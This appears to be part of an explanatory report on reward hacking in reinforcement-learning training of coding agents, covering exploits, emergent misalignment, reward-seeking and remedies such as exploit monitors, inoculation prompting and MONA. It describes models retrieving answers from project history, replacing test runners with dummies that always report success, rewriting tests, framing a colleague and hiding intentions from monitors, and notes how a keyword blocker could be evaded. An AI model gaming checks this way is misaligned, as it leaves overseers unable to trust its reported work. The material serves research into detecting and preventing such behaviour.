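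The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), about a programming model from Alibaba, describes this problem in a real training run. The tasks came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so the correct fixes were already public. The developers removed the obvious leaks, such as links to the original project and the record of later changes. Without further protection, the model still learned other ways to get the fixes as it became more capable, such as trying to reconnect its copy of the project to GitHub or downloading the project's history again.

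Agents need the internet to install software and read documentation, so the developers kept it available and blocked only commands that contained both a link to a code repository and a word such as "git" or "curl", which programmers use for downloads. They also sent the agent a message explaining what it was not allowed to do. In the run with this blocker, the agent learned to work for longer, and its average number of turns per task rose from 50 to 130.

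The developers inspected records of the agent's work and concluded that the blocker had effectively eliminated the exploits. But they give no exploit rates, and an agent could probably assemble the link from two halves to evade a rule that looks for certain words.

Other developers have had the same problem. Researchers trained another model on tasks that still contained the later fixes, and tracked its cheating by counting commands such as "git log --all", which lists a project's full history (*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, 2026). *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that copied the code they were supposed to write from a leftover build folder or from a second copy of the project elsewhere on the machine.

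### Cheating on new tasks

An agent that has learned to search a project's history for fixes might have learned only that trick, or it might have become more likely to cheat in general. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, a behavior called reward tampering, without having been trained to do so.

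The models tampered in less than 1% of attempts. But retraining them not to game the earlier tasks did not eliminate the behaviour, and neither did training them to be harmless. The researchers had designed the sequence of tasks to lead towards tampering, so the experiment shows that such a progression is possible, not that it is likely in ordinary training.

Training on exploits can make a model better at cheating, more inclined to cheat, or both. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, Qwen models used other exploits more often, but only when researchers asked them to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked. The Qwen models seem to have mainly become better at cheating, while the GPT-OSS models also became more willing to cheat.

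In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a wide range of exploitable programming tasks without telling them about the exploits. They designed one set of tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them, but GPT-OSS found one that did. It replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success.

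Both models then cheated more often on unfamiliar tasks, including a chess game against a strong program. But they often tried the first exploit they came up with and stopped if it failed. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of tricks and a mild preference for using them, not a general drive to maximise reward.

Cheating can also pass from one model to another. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that a student model cheated more after fine-tuning on the output of a teacher model that had learned to cheat. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, so an exploit could outlast the faulty task that first rewarded it.

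The models in these experiments trained on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) instead tested models that developers had already released. They built eight settings where a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, a customer-service agent could send its rating link only to friendly customers. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales.

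One study compared four pairs of models, each made up of a model and a version of it trained further, partly with reinforcement learning. In every pair, the version with further training gamed the settings more often, by 32% to 170%. A 170% increase would raise a rate of 10% to 27%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, as one would expect if the models had learned the behaviour largely from coding tasks.

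Some of the increase may reflect greater ability to cheat rather than greater willingness, since the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on the harder tasks to have the chance. Nobody knows how many exploits these models were rewarded for in training. Still, the result suggests that the effect also occurs outside experiments designed to produce it.

### Wider misbehaviour

More worryingly, a model that learns to cheat might also learn to deceive people or sabotage their work. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can produce it too.

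In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reward hacking could have the same effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with openly available models, and they describe its design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

The Anthropic researchers first taught a model about exploits, either by describing them in its instructions or by training it on invented articles about them. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that were vulnerable to the exploits and came from Anthropic's own training. The model could stop the test program before it checked anything, return an object that compared as equal to every correct answer, or change the test report to read "passed". The researchers then tested the model on unrelated tasks.

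According to Yudelson and Ivanov, the misbehaviour was strong and consistent, and included sabotage, cooperation with malicious people, and pretending to share the developers' aims. Rogero adds that training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

The tasks were real, but the model was given articles or instructions that helped it find the exploits. Yudelson and Ivanov say that Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get its model to discover them without this help.

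The models that Golechha and colleagues trained cheated consistently, but their other misbehaviour varied. In one test, the model is a trading assistant that will gain influence if a human colleague is caught breaking the rules, and it can invent a violation. The worst model trained on articles alone framed the colleague in 65% of trials, but it misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% of trials on the three other reported tests. Training on the articles alone also made two of the four models behave somewhat worse before any reinforcement learning.

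In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, and did not rise in runs where it never learned to. Yudelson and Ivanov, by contrast, saw essentially no misbehaviour beyond cheating, even on the tests from the Anthropic experiment.

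| Experiment | Models | How the models learned of the exploits | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's | Invented articles or instructions | Strong and consistent |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Instructions, with or without invented articles | Clear increase |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Invented articles, instructions or both | Inconsistent |
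| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120b | Trial and error | Essentially none |

Describing the exploits in advance may matter because it teaches the model that they all count as "reward hacking", which its earlier training data probably associates with bad AI. A model that finds the same tricks by trial and error may never connect them with reward hacking. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this. Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied tasks than Golechha and colleagues did, and suspect their own training may have been too weak.

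### Following the grader

A model can also learn to care about what its grader rewards, regardless of what its users or developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but some stray text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should please the grader, and answered 4.

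Reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. For example, a model can hack its reward by skipping difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about the grader. A reward-seeking model may behave well if it predicts that the grader rewards good behaviour.

The researchers measure reward-seeking by training two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents describe a grader that rewards one style of code and a developer that prefers the opposite style. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies use the first style. If the first copy uses it 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour.

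Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed near zero.

The later version's honesty also depended more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, a model promised a supervisor not to use a tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without it. Whether the later version kept its promise depended heavily on whether the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty or rewarding finishing the task. A model like this could do well on honesty tests just because it recognises that someone is grading its honesty.

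The researchers checked the method on two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. The average gap was 86 points for Redwood's version of GPT-OSS-120b, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed far less for its version of Kimi K2.5, which had learned reward hacking less thoroughly. These may be the models that Yudelson and Ivanov trained. If so, a model can become much more responsive to its grader without becoming malicious in other ways.

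The evidence from o3 comes from one training run, and the researchers had to implant the beliefs. But the method measures behaviour instead of relying on a model's written reasoning, which may not mention the grader.

### A sceptical review

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of behaviour that could lead people to lose control of AI. Three of the reviewers rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole subject, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They judged the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely reward hacking is.

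Their rating rests on only two studies, the tampering experiment by Denison and colleagues and one that found that reasoning models gamed their instructions in a single kind of task. Uuk and colleagues doubt that either shows how often such behaviour would arise without special prompts or a carefully arranged sequence of tasks.

They searched for studies only up to August 2025, so the rating leaves out the Anthropic experiment and everything after it. Later work addresses part of their objection by showing that models now cheat during ordinary training runs, and that released models cheat on tasks unlike the ones they trained on. But the objection still applies to wider misbehaviour, which disappeared in the one experiment in the table where models had to find the exploits themselves.

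### Better tests

The simplest way to stop a model learning from exploits is to make them fail. In the earlier example, if looking up a fix passed only 30% of the time and honest work passed 40%, each round of training would make looking it up less common. Thaman's experiment showed that restricting access to the scoring can remove most exploits without making the tasks harder to solve. *Maco-RL* likewise deleted leftover copies of the answers and restored the original test files before scoring.

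Tests can also be wrong without anyone tampering with them. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team gives examples of tests that check something unrelated to the instructions or treat a spelling mistake as the correct output. An honest agent can't pass such tests except by luck, so an exploit may be the only behaviour that earns a reward.

The team built an agent to find these tasks before training. Different versions of the agent scored 91 to 95 at judging whether instructions were clear, but only 75 to 81 at judging whether the tests matched the instructions. The scale runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of three programming benchmarks and made little difference on the third.

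Cleaning up the tasks did not remove every shortcut. The team's model passed about 60% of a further set of training attempts. It passed only 47% of the attempts in which it altered the tests, though it may have altered them mostly when it was already stuck. It passed 72% of the attempts in which it retrieved an existing solution, so training still favored retrieving solutions.

### Penalties for detected exploits

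The Qwen team therefore added a monitor that reads a record of the agent's commands, file changes and internet access. If the record matches a kind of exploit on a list of known ones, the training algorithm penalises the text that produced the exploit. After each stage of training, another agent looks for new exploits and adds recurring ones to the list.

The team compared models trained with and without the monitor on three programming benchmarks. The average results were:

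| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no detected exploit | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected exploit | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Total passed | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have preferred the model that cheated more. Passes without a detected exploit rose by half, but this probably overstates the gain in programming skill, because the first model surely cheated on some tasks it could have solved honestly.

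The larger problem is that the team used the same monitor to train the model and to judge the result. If the model had learned an exploit missing from the list, the team would have counted it as a legitimate solution. The result would be more convincing if people independently read a sample of the "clean" passes.

This monitor examines the agent's actions. Rogero warns that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while it keeps cheating.

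### Why checks fall behind

The Qwen team argues that checking work has become harder than producing it. A useful check must be practical to run many times, reflect what people want, and hold up against a model optimized to pass it. Tests are easy to run repeatedly and fairly hard to fool, but they cover only part of what people want. A language model can assess more of it but is easier to fool. Human experts are good at judging what people want and are hard to fool, but they cannot review millions of attempts.

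In the team's work on websites, a model first judged each site from its code and screenshots, and the agent in training learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. The team then built a judge that clicked buttons and filled in forms in a real browser. With this judge, the code stopped getting longer and the websites improved, though the judge still has to choose which buttons to press.

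The team also suggests learning from users' reactions, which it considers faithful and fairly robust. When software engineers worked with a coding assistant, 20% of their follow-up messages showed dissatisfaction and only 3.5% showed approval. These engineers could usually tell whether the code worked. But the sycophantic version of GPT-4o also learned partly from users' ratings, so the method probably depends on users being able to check what they receive.

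The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward will keep working as models improve, and that developers must keep updating their checks. The team goes too far in calling reward hacking inevitable, since the theorem by Skalse and colleagues does not show that training will find a hack. But the team's monitor needed updating throughout training, which supports its advice to developers.

### Permitting the exploit

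If some exploits will earn rewards anyway, developers can try to limit what else the model learns from them. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. Cheating is then consistent with being well behaved, so the model may be less likely to learn from it that it is the sort of model that does forbidden things.

Of the remedies that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried, inoculation prompting prevented wider misbehaviour most reliably. Jose and Stastny confirmed the effect on Llama. The inoculated models still cheated but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. But Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit, and on two of their tests, models with inoculation prompts misbehaved the most.

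Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse by telling their models, partway through training, that cheating was evil and they must never do it. The models briefly cheated less, then went back to it. This caused no wider misbehaviour either, although the theory predicts it would.

Inoculation prompting doesn't reduce cheating during training, and in Golechha and colleagues' experiment the models learned to cheat soonest when they were prompted to. It also requires the developer to control the training prompt. Jose and Stastny therefore tested whether they could inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults.

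When Jose and Stastny questioned the model, it accepted the idea, and it defended the idea in debates. A developer who had only asked for its views would have thought the method had worked. But after the model learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models without the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for the others. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents, which were supposed to break the link between cheating and misbehaviour, strengthened it.

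### Rewarding forecasts instead of results

MONA, a method from 2025, changes which rewards an action can earn. An overseer forecasts how useful each step will be, and this forecast replaces the later rewards in the action's credit:

ordinary credit = r + γV(s′)

MONA credit = r + F(s, a)

As before, r is the immediate reward and V(s′) is the value of the next state. F(s, a) is the overseer's forecast for taking action a in state s.

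Suppose the server-hall agent can recalibrate the temperature sensor to read two degrees too low. The agent loses 1 point immediately, but can then slow the fans and earn 50 extra points over the day. Ignoring discounting, ordinary training gives the recalibration a credit of −1 + 50 = 49, so the agent learns to do it. Under MONA, the operator evaluates the recalibration before its results are known. If she expects it to do harm and gives it −5, its credit is −1 − 5 = −6. MONA does not count the later 50 points, so the agent has no reason to learn a plan whose first step looks bad to her.

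MONA doesn't help when a single action both exploits the check and collects the reward, because r is then already wrong. MONA also depends on the operator's judgement. If she mistakes the recalibration for routine maintenance and gives it +3, the recalibration's credit is +2 and the agent will learn to do it.

An overseer can also reject good ideas. One who saw only the extra power that the commercial cooling agents used in the cooling towers would have trained them not to use it, even though the energy meter would have shown that it reduced total energy use.
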